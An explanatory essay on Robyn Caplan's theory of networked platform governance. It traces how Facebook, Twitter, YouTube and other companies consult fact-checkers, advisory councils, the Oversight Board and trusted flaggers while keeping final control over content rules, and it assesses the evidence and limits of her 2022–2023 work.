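# Robyn Caplan's theory of networked platform governance and the democratic platform

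## How platforms began to share responsibility for content rules, 2016–2021

Networked platform governance is Robyn Caplan's theory about who makes the rules for what people may post online. She argues that companies such as Facebook and Twitter consult charities, academics, government agencies and their own users about those rules, but keep the final decision. The "democratic platform" in the subtitle of her main article on the subject refers to how these companies present themselves when they describe this consultation, and Caplan doubts that portrayal.

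Caplan is an assistant professor of public policy who studies how relations within and between organisations shape content moderation, according to Duke University's *Robyn Caplan*. Earlier, she worked for digital media companies, including Gawker and America Online, and then joined Data & Society, a research nonprofit. A grant there to study who controls the public sphere in an era of algorithms changed the course of her career, according to the Sanford School of Public Policy.

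### Platforms and their governance

Following the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, Caplan defines a platform as a service that hosts, organises, circulates and moderates what its users post but produces little of it. Facebook, YouTube and Reddit are platforms, but a newspaper's website is not, because its own staff write most of what appears there. Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules about what users may post. It includes both writing a rule against bullying and deciding whether a particular joke about a classmate breaks it.

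Caplan (2023), in *Networked Platform Governance*, uses the term "platform governance" in three senses. Governance *of* platforms means the rules and pressures that others place on them through laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which sets duties for online services, and voluntary schemes such as the Global Network Initiative. Governance *by* platforms means the rules that companies place on users through terms of service, privacy policies and content rules, and through interface design, since leaving out a button can restrain users as effectively as a written ban. Governance *through* platforms means users governing one another, as when volunteer moderators remove a member from a discussion group.

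Outsiders who help a company apply its rules do not fit neatly into this scheme. A fact-checker who reviews posts for Facebook neither regulates the company nor belongs to its staff. Caplan's later theory is largely about such outsiders, and the history she gives for it begins with a promise to rely on them.

### The fact-checking partnership

On 19 November 2016, less than two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, Facebook's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted a message about false news on his Facebook page. Critics had argued since the election that invented stories on the site had helped Trump. The BBC's *Facebook fake news* (2016) reported that Zuckerberg had at first called that idea "crazy" and said that over 99% of Facebook's content was authentic. His new post took the problem more seriously but limited the company's role in solving it. In a passage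 quoted by PBS, he wrote, "We do not want to be arbiters of truth ourselves", and said Facebook would rely instead on "our community and trusted third parties".

Zuckerberg had used the phrase before. Fortune (2016) had reported it five days earlier and objected that Facebook was already doing what he said it didn't do. But Facebook had a recent reason to avoid looking like an editor. In May 2016 it had faced accusations that the staff who ran its Trending section were politically biased, and on 26 August it laid them off and gave the job to engineers, according to iMediaEthics' *Mark Zuckerberg on How Facebook will try to Stop Fake News*.

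The post described seven projects, which Mantzarlis (2016) listed for the journalism institute Poynter. Facebook would handle three itself: better software for detecting misinformation, a higher bar for the "related articles" under a link, and advertising rules to take the profit out of made-up news. The other four involved outsiders. Users would get an easier way to report false stories, fact-checking organisations would verify stories, warnings might appear on stories that either group had flagged, and Facebook would keep asking journalists for advice. Zuckerberg explained that user reports were one of several signals, along with others such as people posting links to the myth-busting site Snopes. Facebook still weighed these signals itself, decided which stories it could confidently call misinformation, and showed those to fewer people.

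Third-party verification became a formal partnership over the following months. Facebook relied on Poynter to certify the fact-checking organisations, an arrangement Caplan describes in *Networked Governance* (2022), drawing on the work of the governance scholar Rotem Medzini. Certified organisations got tools for finding and reviewing suspect stories. Mike Ananny, who studied the partnership in 2018, thought Facebook was trying to draw on its partners' cultural power, technological skill and notion of public service.

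Fact-checkers' ratings were more than advice. Mündges (2026) explains in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that a "false" rating cut a post's reach. Automated systems at Meta, Facebook's parent company, then found and labelled copies of the same claim. In the EU alone, Meta counted 49.34 million pieces of content with a fact-check label in 2025. Fact-checkers could not have labelled that many by hand, so Meta's software must have placed most of the labels.

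Facebook kept control of the other decisions about the fact-checking programme, including whether to close it. It decided how much a bad rating would reduce a post's reach and which posts counted as copies. It also decided whose posts the fact-checkers could check. For years it forbade them to flag posts by politicians, a large exemption given that an election had prompted the programme. Meta also discourages them from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country.

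According to the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. It would also introduce Community Notes, a system in which users write short corrections and other users rate them. The US fact-checking programme closed on 7 April 2025, according to Primicias' *Meta anuncia el fin de su programa de verificación de datos* (2025). Zuckerberg had earlier said that the company would rely on both its community and third parties, but in the United States it now relies only on the community. Meta's reasons had hardly changed since 2016. On its *Community Notes* page, Meta still writes that it should not be "the arbiters of truth", and that the community, not Meta, decides what gets rated or written.

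Unlike a fact-check, a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, applies to a single post, and does not reduce that post's reach. Mündges counts just over 50,000 published notes in the first year and a half and compares them with the 49 million European labels. The comparison is rough because the markets and periods differ and only the European figure includes automatically matched copies. But those copies matter a lot when hundreds of pages post the same invented story, because under the notes system each copy needs its own note and round of voting.

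The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes from the month before and found that about a quarter concerned US politics. Many of them offered opinion or needless context instead of checking facts, but some corrected politicians, which professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to do. The change therefore moved a limited power from one group of outsiders, certified organisations, to another, a large and mostly anonymous crowd, under a publication rule that Meta chose.

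Meta's partnership with fact-checkers survives outside the United States for now. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It said it hoped to end the need for fact-checkers there but gave no timeline. During the test, the public sees no notes and fact-checking continues unchanged, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. Within a day, the Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because note writers often rely on fact-checkers' work, The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported. In Europe, Meta (2026) told the monitors of the EU's disinformation code only that it was continuing to evaluate its practices in light of the January 2025 announcement.

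### Advisory councils

Several companies set up standing bodies of outsiders to advise on the rules themselves, rather than judge individual posts as fact-checkers did. Facebook has had a Safety Advisory Board of online-safety organisations since at least 2012, so the practice is older than the crisis of 2016. Twitter founded a Trust and Safety Council of nonprofits, academics and grassroots groups, which Elon Musk dissolved in 2022. Three more companies followed in 2020. TikTok announced a Content Advisory Council in March and a separate council for Asia and the Pacific in September. Twitch, a live-streaming service popular with gamers, announced a Safety Advisory Council in May that includes some of its own streamers as well as experts. In December, Pinterest formed an Inclusion Advisory Council with the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

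These councils had less formal power than the fact-checkers. Caplan writes in her 2022 paper that members serve voluntarily and that a platform does not have to adopt their recommendations or even respond to them.

### Platforms as private governors

Most scholars of the period described platforms as companies that governed speech by themselves. Nicolas Suzor wrote of "private governance", and the legal scholar Kate Klonick called the platforms "the new governors" of online speech in a 2018 law review article. Looking back in 2022, Brenda Dvoskin found a "broad consensus" that platforms held outsized power and had in many ways taken over the state's role in regulating speech. There were good grounds for this view, since the companies wrote their rules largely out of public view and users who lost a post or an account often could not learn why.

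Gillespie (2018) argued in *Custodians of the Internet* that platforms should "share the tools to govern collectively", a line Caplan quotes. She observes that the councils and partnerships appear, on the surface, to answer that call. She also cites Natali Helberger and colleagues, who argued that platforms, users and states already shared power over what happens online, though often unequally. She found a lack of research on the interactions between people inside these companies and people outside them. If platforms were already taking outside advice, a theory of unilateral rule was incomplete and offered no way to judge whether that advice made a difference.

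### Three ways to moderate

Caplan's first large study of the subject, *Content or Context Moderation?* (2018), drew on interviews with representatives of 10 platforms of different sizes and business models, and sorted their methods into three types. Debate at the time centred on Facebook, which the study's abstract describes as "a rare type of organization" in this field. Gillespie and several colleagues also objected to this narrow focus in *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (2020), writing that critics used Facebook and YouTube as stand-ins for every platform and that scholars tended to study one large service at a time.

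Vimeo, a video site, uses *artisanal* moderation. A small in-house team reviews cases one by one with little automation, and the people who enforce the rules tend to work alongside those who write them, or to be the same people. Such teams usually have between 5 and 200 people, according to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe.

Reddit and Wikimedia, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, use *community-reliant* moderation. A small policy team at the parent organisation sets general rules, and volunteers enforce them and add rules for their own part of the site.

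Facebook and Google practice *industrial* moderation. One team writes policy, and a much larger team applies it with the help of automated tools. Facebook expected to have 20,000 people on this work by the end of 2018. The companies aim to create a "decision factory" that gives the same answer to the same question everywhere.

All three types face a trade-off between context and consistency. Take a slur that members of a minority use among themselves. A moderator who knows the group can tell banter from abuse, but another might judge the same post differently, so users cannot predict the result. A flat ban on the word is easy to understand and thousands of reviewers can apply it consistently, but it also punishes the people it was meant to protect. Artisanal teams can debate individual cases, though their informal habits produce uneven results as the site grows. Industrial companies must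 turn values such as respect into training manuals, which lose the local detail. Community-reliant sites get local knowledge from their volunteers, but relations between volunteers and the parent organisation are sometimes strained.

The types also help explain why the same law can affect two companies differently. Under US copyright rules, for example, a large platform can automate its removals, while a small one has to do them by hand. Caplan concluded that the public should adapt its expectations and regulation to the type of organisation.

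Caplan's sample of ten companies is small, and their representatives were describing their own employers. Her categories also overlap. In *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (2018), Gillespie had already described moderation as starting out artisanal and becoming industrial, and Caplan too found that companies often make this change as they grow. Google and Facebook both began with artisanal moderation. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Policy Models* keeps her terms but points out that a platform can be both community-reliant and industrial. It therefore classifies services as artisanal or industrial and as centralised or community-reliant, which gives four types. Reddit and Wikipedia, which Caplan put in the same category, fall into different types. That seems right, because Reddit employs professional moderators to police its volunteers, while Wikipedia leaves far more to its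 editors.

The 2018 study is useful for the later theory because of the problem it found in the industrial type. A company that writes one rule for the whole world needs knowledge of subjects such as Myanmar or eating disorders, which its own staff often lack. This gives it a practical reason to bring in outsiders, apart from any wish to look democratic.

Caplan returned to the subject in *The Artisan and the Decision Factory* (2021), a chapter in a book on digital technology and democracy. The title refers to the two ends of the earlier scheme, and the subtitle describes both as "private speech governance". Two years later, when she set out to revise the view of platforms as private governors, she cited her own chapter alongside Suzor's book as an example of scholarship that takes that view.

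## Networked governance: the concept Caplan set out in 2022

Caplan first made that revision in a short white paper for the Yale Journal of Law and Technology. In it, she borrows the term "networked governance" from political science, where it means decision-making through relations among organisations that are autonomous but depend on one another. She applies it to platforms' dealings with outsiders over content rules. Pinterest's work with an eating-disorder charity fits this definition fairly well. Neither organisation can give the other orders, but Pinterest needs the charity's knowledge, and the charity needs Pinterest's cooperation to change what users see.

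The definition fits less well where the dependence is mostly on one side. A charity that loses its contacts at a platform loses its influence over the rules, while the company can usually find another adviser or do without. Much of Caplan's theory is about this imbalance. She is less clear about whether networked governance is something companies do or a way they talk. The white paper concerns how platforms are "conceptualizing" the involvement of outsiders, and in the 2023 article Caplan refers to the "discourse (and occasionally, practices)" that companies have taken up. She notes that the companies don't use the term "networked governance" themselves.

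### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists became interested in governance networks in the 1990s, when many were turning from "government", meaning formal rule by the state, to "governance", which also includes companies, markets and international agreements. States were outsourcing more of their work, so the formal structure of government no longer showed who made policy. Caplan traces the idea back further, to pluralists such as Robert Dahl, who in 1961 explained political outcomes as the result of competition among unequal interest groups. From organisational sociology she takes the premise that no organisation acts in isolation, so research should focus on how organisations deal with each other.

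Caplan cautions against seeing networks as inherently egalitarian, though they can sound that way because scholars usually contrast them with hierarchies and markets. She cites Alexander Galloway and Eugene Thacker, who pointed out that the US military, a hierarchy, had mastered the network form. She also cites Emma Porio's finding that decentralisation in Manila promoted democracy while selectively strengthening the old political elites.

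Governments had used networks to draw outsiders into public policy. On platforms, Caplan argues, the company takes over the state's role as the main decision-maker, and government agencies join charities and academics among those it consults. But an agency may also have legal power over the company asking its advice, so a regulator's feedback on a rule can carry a threat that a charity's never does. Caplan's broad category of external stakeholders does not distinguish regulators from charities.

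Regulators can also shape the network from outside. Caplan cites Dvoskin's observation that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to consult civil society. The law also creates new participants, as Kira explains in *Regulatory intermediaries in content moderation* (2025). Under Article 21, users can take a dispute over a removed post to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to accept the result.

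### Three forms of network

Caplan relies on the management scholars Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis for the structure of networks. In *Modes of Network Governance*, they define a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that work towards a collective goal as well as their own goals. They object that researchers treated all networks as the same, and propose sorting them by whether a central organisation runs the network and whether that organisation is an ordinary member.

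In *shared governance*, the members deal directly with one another and make decisions together, with roughly equal power and no central body. In a network run by a *lead organisation*, one member coordinates the main activities and makes or channels the key decisions, as a police department may do in community policing or a studio in film production. A *network administrative organisation* is a separate body that exists only to run the network. It may be a single facilitator or an office with staff and a board. Provan and Kenis give the example of two networks of wood-processing firms, each guided by a nonprofit.

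They argue that each form suits a different kind of network. Shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations that trust one another and agree on their goals. A lead organisation suits a moderate number of members who agree less and mainly trust the organisation at the centre. An administrative organisation suits larger networks that need specialist coordination. By this reasoning, a platform's central position is not necessarily a power grab. In 2016 Twitter planned to expand its Trust and Safety Council beyond 40 members, far too many for shared governance.

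Caplan places platforms at the "highly brokered" end of the scale, where members deal mainly with one central organisation and little with each other. She presents the administrative organisation as a midpoint between shared and brokered governance, but in Provan and Kenis's scheme it is also a brokered form, and differs from a lead organisation because it stands outside the membership. "Highly brokered" could therefore describe either form. Caplan means a lead organisation, a term she also uses, since the company provides the service, chooses its advisers and makes the decisions.

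Provan and Kenis also predict how networks change. A network with a lead organisation may later hand its coordination to an administrative organisation, but it is unlikely to move to shared governance, because the leader's role has become entrenched. If they are right, advisory councils are unlikely to develop into power-sharing. The prediction needs more testing, though. In *Modes of network governance revisited*, Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues reviewed 184 empirical studies that cited the original paper, and wrote that the field still lacked systematic evidence on which form works under which conditions. The largest group of studies concerned health and social work, where, unlike on a platform, no single member owns the space in which the other members' clients talk.

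### The Oversight Board as a third form

Caplan likens Facebook's Oversight Board to a network administrative organisation in a brief parenthesis. She does not argue the point, but the resemblance is easy to see. Gulati (2023) writes in *Meta's Oversight Board and Transnational Hybrid Adjudication* that Facebook announced plans for an independent review body in 2018 and, within two years, had consulted users and experts worldwide, selected members and seen the first decisions. The Board has its own charter and bylaws, and a trust manages it. A speaker argued in Digital Watch's *Best practices of self- and co-regulation of platforms* that the trustees shield the Board from the company, including financially. Kira notes that Meta appointed all 20 founding members, but the Board now chooses new ones itself.

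The Oversight Board only partly resembles an administrative organisation, which coordinates a network by settling conflicts among members, building trust and representing them to outsiders. The Board rules on posts, while Meta itself manages its relations with fact-checkers, safety charities and academics. The Board's members are not delegates of those groups. It is closer to an appeals body that a lead organisation has attached to its own network.

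The Board's independence has limits too. Kira points out that it would not qualify as a settlement body under the DSA, because Meta set it up and funds it, it covers only Meta's services, and it picks its own cases. It hears a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. It can overturn a decision but cannot choose a middle course such as showing the post to fewer people. In Botero Marino and Tuchtfeld (2021), *Quasi-Judicial Oversight Mechanisms for Social Platforms*, a member of the Board resists the word "court" and prefers an external, autonomous supervisory board "as a self-regulatory mechanism". That description makes the Board a form of self-regulation, which Caplan wants to separate from networked governance.

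### Neighbouring concepts

Of these related concepts, *multistakeholderism* is the closest to networked governance. Scholars of internet governance use the term for arrangements in which different classes of actor, such as states, firms and civil society, govern together under procedural rules that spread authority among them. Caplan distinguishes networked governance by its inequality, since participants need not have the same information, support or means of communication. Inequality alone does not reliably distinguish the two, because participants in multistakeholder bodies often have unequal access as well, as Caplan acknowledges. The rules on authority distinguish them more clearly. A platform chooses the members of its advisory council and does not have to give them a vote, whereas Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, which Kira studied, has 21 seats divided among government, business,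 civil society and science, and the non-governmental groups elect their own representatives.

In *self-regulation*, an industry or company writes and enforces its own rules. Caplan's networks are also voluntary, but they are mainly for sharing information and advice, and most of the outsiders who take part have no power to set rules.

*Enhanced self-regulation* (Medzini, 2021) is harder to separate from networked governance. Medzini traced how Facebook moved from a "thin" regime to one that gave some responsibilities to intermediaries inside and outside the company. The distinguishing feature is delegation, as in Poynter's certification of fact-checkers. Medzini asks how a company under public criticism can make its promises credible, while Caplan is more interested in how it involves outsiders without giving up control.

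Networked governance overlaps with self-regulation, however. Caplan opens her 2023 article with the fact-checking partnership as an example of shared responsibility, then concedes in a footnote that Poynter's part in it belongs with Medzini's cases. Kira classes most consultation run by large platforms as "thin self-regulation", where the company controls how outsiders take part. An advisory council can fit both Kira's category and Caplan's. Caplan's is more useful for studying the outsiders and their dealings with the company, but a company whose council fits it may still be regulating itself.

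### Three tensions

Caplan also takes from Provan and Kenis three tensions that anyone running a network has to manage. The first is between *efficiency* and *inclusivity*. Consulting more members takes more time, and in shared governance a few of them often end up doing most of the work and burn out. A lead organisation speeds things up, but the others may lose commitment as the network starts to serve the leader's needs. A platform that asks dozens of groups about a harassment rule will move slowly, but if it asks only the five it already knows, it will finish sooner and favour those who already had access.

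A network's *internal* legitimacy, its acceptance by members, can also conflict with its *external* legitimacy, its acceptance by the public. Provan and Kenis expect a lead organisation to be good at building external legitimacy because the network can benefit from its existing reputation. Platforms seem to reverse this. Caplan argues that as trust in technology companies declines, they draw on their partners' standing. A charity's name on a council's web page may then reassure the public while the charity comes to suspect that the company wanted only its name.

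The last tension is between *stability* and *flexibility*. Members need time to learn each other's strengths, but networks are attractive partly because organisations can form and drop ties as their needs change. Provan and Kenis think lead-organisation networks lean towards stability because the leader tries to keep its position. On platforms, only the company has that stability. It can add a partner when a new problem appears and drop one when priorities change, so partners can't be sure how long they will be involved.

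### Four arrangements compared

The table below illustrates these differences with an advisory council, the Oversight Board, the Global Network Initiative and rule-making by Wikipedia's volunteers. In the Global Network Initiative, technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors agree on standards for handling government demands that affect expression and privacy.

| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | Who sees the information | Who decides | Who can end it |
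|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | The company | The company, which chooses what to share | The company | The company |
| Oversight Board | Users and Meta submit cases, and the Board selects among them | Meta, which supplies material to the Board | The Board on the post, Meta on its rules | Meta provides the money, with a trust in between |
| Global Network Initiative | The members together | Each company, with outside assessors seeing part of it | The members on common standards, each company on its own conduct | The members together, though any company can leave |
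| Wikipedia's volunteers | The editors | Almost anyone, since most discussion is public | The editors, within Wikimedia's general rules | The editors can change their rules, but Wikimedia runs the site |

Only the first two placements on Provan and Kenis's scale are Caplan's. She describes platforms' advisory arrangements as highly brokered and the Oversight Board as something like an administrative organisation. Twitter's council is the clearest example of a highly brokered arrangement. When Musk closed it, members received an email saying it was "not the best structure" for getting outside input.

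Caplan does not place the Global Network Initiative on the scale, and mentions it mainly as one of Medzini's examples of enhanced self-regulation. By Provan and Kenis's definitions, it is a better example of an administrative organisation than the Oversight Board, because several organisations support a separate body to coordinate a common project. No single company owns it, but it has little influence over the ordinary content rules that most users encounter.

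Caplan does not assign Wikipedia to one of Provan and Kenis's forms either. She quotes a Wikimedia representative who described volunteers in each language enforcing "the rules they come up with based on consensus". This is closest to shared governance, but Provan and Kenis wrote about organisations, whereas Wikipedia's editors are individuals. There are also far more editors than the handful of participants shared governance is supposed to suit. The editors manage partly by splitting into language communities and by holding most of their arguments in public, which a company's council rarely does.

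### How much of this was new

Caplan justified the concept by arguing that theories of platform governance tended to emphasise one-way control, and that a "theoretical gap" remained in explaining arrangements where outsiders advise without power to regulate. The first claim is open to challenge. The law professor Evelyn Douek made a similar one, arguing that a "standard picture" in the scholarship reduced moderation to a bureaucracy ruling on individual posts. Kate Klonick (2023), who had called platforms "the new governors", replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that no such picture existed and that scholars had described a system of many actors for over two decades.

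Klonick was defending her own work, but she gave specific examples. Her 2018 article covered pressure on platforms from governments, the media, civil society and users, as well as companies' informal relationships with outside experts. Chinmayi Arun had written about how different teams at Facebook dealt with different ministries, scholars and civil society groups. So Caplan was not the first to observe that outsiders influence content rules, and she cites both scholars.

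The word "networked" was also already in use in the field. In a footnote, Caplan credits the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who published on networked governance, digital platforms and accountability in 2020, after Caplan had begun her own research. Cohen studies networks built around common standards, including those of world trade and the internet, and the power a dominant member gains over them. Caplan works at a smaller scale, studying the councils, partnerships and conversations through which a company gets feedback on its content rules.

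Her claim of a gap is stronger there. A company can listen to many groups and still decide alone, so knowing that many actors influence a platform does not show whether it has given up control. Caplan brought in Provan and Kenis's distinction between shared and brokered networks, which made it possible to ask of each arrangement whether the company had given up control. She also looked across the industry, whereas Medzini had traced only Facebook, and she treated what companies said about their consultations as evidence of how they wanted their power to look.

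## How sixteen companies described their decisions: the 2023 article

Caplan's evidence for how companies wanted their power to look comes mainly from two conferences in 2018, held at Santa Clara University's law school in February and in Washington in May. They were the first two of four events in the Content Moderation at Scale series, which brought together people from industry, universities and civil society. Speakers came from 16 companies. Five ran social networks or forums (Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, Pinterest and NextDoor), four ran video or publishing services (Vimeo, Twitch, Medium and Automattic, the owner of WordPress), and two ran review sites (Yelp and TripAdvisor). The others were Google, Wikimedia, GitHub, Dropbox and the dating site Match.com. Each speaker had about ten minutes to explain how the company ran its moderation, sometimes with an organisational chart, and then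 took questions.

She relied on public statements partly because the consultations are hard to observe. They range from meetings of a formal council to a side conversation between an employee and an expert, and companies have good reasons to limit what researchers see. These two conferences had published full videos and transcripts, and their panels covered how companies organise the work. The conferences also let her compare a wide range of services, including a travel-review site and a host for computer code. She also treats the statements as worth studying in themselves, because they shape what the public believes about a company's power.

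Caplan used discourse analysis, the study of how people use language to present something and what they gain by it. She searched the transcripts for mentions of partnerships, consultation, feedback and outside input on policy, and found about 222 excerpts. She then grouped the excerpts around participation, shared responsibility for rules, and the need for resources and expertise. She read them alongside company blogs, community guidelines, interviews and press coverage.

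This procedure can show how companies talked about outsiders, but not how much outsiders mattered to them. If a speaker spent nine minutes on software and one on charities, the search would pick up mostly the minute on charities. Caplan also acknowledges that she does not test whether consultation changes any rules, so a company that rewrote its policy after every meeting could sound the same as one that ignored all the advice. The talks were five years old when the article came out, and Twitter had since been sold and had closed its council.

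### Federations, courts and legislatures

Many of the speakers compared their companies to governments. Reddit's director of policy called the site a "federal system", because the company sets baseline rules and each community adds its own. Reddit has also described the staff who deal with its volunteer moderators as a "diplomatic corps". The head of legal at Medium, a publishing platform, preferred a comparison to the common law, in which hard cases gradually shape the rules. Automattic's general counsel also likened its written policies to statutes and its edge cases to decades of case law. Facebook representatives described a large meeting held every two weeks as a "mini-legislative session" that considered input from internal teams and outside experts on subjects such as child safety.

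Caplan notes that companies tend to choose metaphors that reflect their size and resources, which fits her earlier distinction between artisanal, community-reliant and industrial moderation. A federation is a natural comparison for Reddit because it has volunteer moderators, while Medium's team was small enough to argue over individual cases much as judges do.

The speakers' legal language may also reflect their profession. Many were lawyers, and often worked in or alongside legal departments. Reddit's policy team, for instance, reported to the general counsel. A lawyer who says "precedent" to other lawyers may mean only that the company tries to treat similar posts alike. Caplan allows for this, but thinks the language also placed the company within a larger process. In her reading, the speakers were acknowledging that they listened to other people and kept central control, more than they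 were claiming to run a private government.

The comparisons are weakest on that point. A federal constitution limits what the central government can do to its states, but Reddit's communities have no such protection if the company rewrites the baseline rules. The people at Facebook's fortnightly meeting are also unelected.

### Participation without a vote

The second finding is that speakers often described ordinary company procedure in the language of democracy. They used "consensus", for example, for both self-government by volunteers and discussion among colleagues. Wikimedia's representative used it for the way volunteer editors in each language agree on rules. Vimeo's used it for moderators settling a difficult case over Slack or by turning their desks around to talk, and Facebook's used it for the biweekly meeting.

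GitHub, the code host, opened up its policy process more than most of the companies. It published its policies under a licence that let others reuse them, and invited users to contribute changes to the text. At the other companies, participation was usually limited to feedback. Twitch employees collected concerns from creators, the streamers who may earn money on the site. Pinterest took advice from subject experts as well as its own lawyers and public relations team.

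Speakers also valued "diversity". They sometimes meant the backgrounds of the people making judgements, but often meant diversity of opinion, which a company can increase by asking more people without changing who decides. Many also stressed transparency. Dropbox's representative tied it to trustworthiness, and Google's called it "a huge goal". Several companies pointed to their transparency reports or their work with Lumen, a Harvard project that collects and studies requests to remove online material. Such records help outsiders check decisions after they are made, but don't give them a part in the decision-making.

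Del Harvey, then Twitter's vice president of trust and safety, was the most direct about the limits on contributors' influence. She called contributors the "lifeblood" of policy-making but said they had a "voice, but not a vote". The contributors she listed included Twitter's own public policy and user services teams, as well as the Trust and Safety Council and other outside experts. She was therefore distinguishing the small group that set policy from everyone else, including some Twitter employees.

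Medium's head of legal said that staff argued over complex cases in what he called a "Socratic" way and eventually voted. He added that, as the company's lawyer, he would have more to say than others, and that the executives would weigh in at the end.

### Knowledge the companies lacked

The speakers also admitted to gaps in knowledge. Caplan's 2018 study had found these gaps at industrial companies, but small companies had them too. Most platforms operated worldwide with small teams or teams based mainly in the United States. When nobody at Vimeo could read the language of a flagged video, moderators looked for visual clues such as swastikas, or found a language expert in the company or at a contractor. Pinterest consulted groups such as the National Eating Disorder Association and the National Network to End Domestic Violence on subjects where it lacked expertise. A Facebook representative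 said that a ban on bullying is useless without detailed guidance on what bullying is, and that expert groups helped the company write that guidance. Facebook's Safety Advisory Board included an Indian women's empowerment group and an Australian anti-bullying movement.

A company might consult a charity for its expertise, just as it might hire a translator, and it needs no theory of democracy to do so. Citizens have a different claim to take part, which is that the rules will apply to them. The speakers tended not to distinguish between these two reasons for involving people. Harvey said that working with partners helped Twitter act quickly and accurately, and that it also built good faith with people who had assumed the company didn't care. She also said that staff often approached people they already knew or whom someone had recommended, which is a quick way to find experts but a poor way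 to learn who has been left out.

Speakers also said that moderation needed people because it depended on context. Twitch's representative said that a machine would have to understand gaming culture, its history and the meaning of emotes, the small images that viewers post in chat. Facebook's representative said that software could flag a post but a person had to decide whether it broke the rules, although Zuckerberg had told Congress that artificial intelligence would solve the problem. These judgements were about the software of 2018 and don't show what current systems can interpret. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) report in *There is literally zero funding* that by 2026 outside organisations were using AI tools to scan platforms and list potentially illegal posts for people to check.

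### What "the democratic platform" means

The article's subtitle is "The Construction of the Democratic Platform", but Caplan never defines "democratic platform" in the text. Her findings suggest fairly clearly that it means a company that appears to make its rules by deliberating and consulting with the people they affect, while it keeps the final decision. "Construction" refers to how companies build that appearance, through words such as "legislative", "consensus" and "voice" and the councils and partnerships those words refer to.

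Much of this vocabulary isn't specifically democratic, since courts follow precedent and ministries consult experts even in countries without free elections. The companies left out any means for users or partners to overrule or replace the people in charge. One of Caplan's headings, "Bureaucracy as Democracy", describes this substitution well.

This evidence is too weak to call the image a deception. Harvey and Medium's lawyer both described the limits of participation in front of an audience, and anyone can watch the recordings. The article also doesn't examine what users believed, only how the companies presented themselves.

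### Trusted flaggers

Some partners do more than advise and are part of a company's daily operations. Caplan gives trusted flaggers as an example. Any user can flag a post for review, but trusted flaggers get special tools or a place near the front of the queue.

YouTube started its programme in 2012 as a kind of communal volunteer effort, according to Tubefilter (2022). It invited individual users with a record of accurate flagging, as well as organisations, and gave them a tool for reporting many videos at once. In 2022 it dropped the individuals, who were the participants who most resembled a community. The programme, now called Priority Flagger, admits only government agencies and non-governmental organisations.

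The remaining members get a direct web form and priority review, and can see the decisions on what they report. YouTube says that its moderators judge their reports by the same standards as anyone else's. Members must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and YouTube can change or suspend the programme at its sole discretion. In practice, this is close to Harvey's formula, because members have a louder voice than other users but still no vote. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube's wider network has over 300 government and non-governmental partners.

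The DSA created a legal trusted flagger status in the European Union. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, award it to organisations that can show expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Platforms must give their notices priority. These flaggers report content they consider illegal, while YouTube's own partners report breaches of its rules. Google's *View our partner programmes* describes the two channels as separate. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* that regulators had appointed 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026.

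The law therefore changes one important part of the brokered arrangement that Caplan describes, because a platform no longer chooses these partners and can't dismiss them. The platform still decides what happens to each post and can keep running its own scheme. A study for the Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*.

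Trusted flaggers have legal status under the DSA but still find the work difficult, according to interviews that Sekwenz and colleagues held with representatives of seven of them in late 2025. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. None received extra money for the role, and staff often fitted it around other duties. Each platform had its own reporting form. One flagger used to send Meta its reports by email but now had to submit them through a form that accepted 20 links at a time, and another described a form that accepted ten links and expired after an hour. One interviewee's organisation had sent dozens of reports but thought that fewer than ten appeared in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Some interviewees suspected that platforms were recording removals under their own terms of service instead of under the law. The sample is small, and the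 researchers did not interview the platforms, but no participant in a later workshop disputed these themes.

Appelman and Leerssen (2022), in *On "Trusted" Flaggers*, set out three competing ways to understand trusted flagger arrangements. Their essay appeared in the same Yale series as Caplan's white paper, before the DSA was final. The most hopeful view is that trusted flaggers bring expertise and inclusion. A group that works with victims of hate speech may recognise abuse that a distant reviewer would miss, and it gives those victims some influence over a system that often fails them.

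A more pessimistic view is that flagging gives unaccountable power to groups that are already powerful. Police forces and copyright holders have the resources to monitor platforms at scale, and a government agency that asks for a removal may avoid constitutional limits on state censorship. Users whose posts are removed usually can't find out who complained. The remaining view is that the partnerships mostly help a company look inclusive while its main operations stay the same.

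Appelman and Leerssen support the last view by noting that in 2021, Facebook's own systems found 96.5% of the hate speech it removed, which left little for anyone else to report. They argue that outsiders gain real influence only when they can supply material to the automated systems. The paradox, they write, is that "the more a party is trusted, the less it needs to flag." A copyright holder, for instance, can give YouTube a reference file that its software uses to find matching videos. Hotlines for child sexual abuse material similarly provide databases of known images.

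Under the DSA, trusted flaggers still send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group commenting on the Commission's draft guidelines for the scheme. But the number of notices is a poor measure of their value, since a report of child abuse and a complaint about a fake handbag each count as one. Euroconsumers itself stresses the quality of the notices. Trusted flaggers send too few notices to replace a platform's own moderation, but they could still matter a great deal in particular fields.

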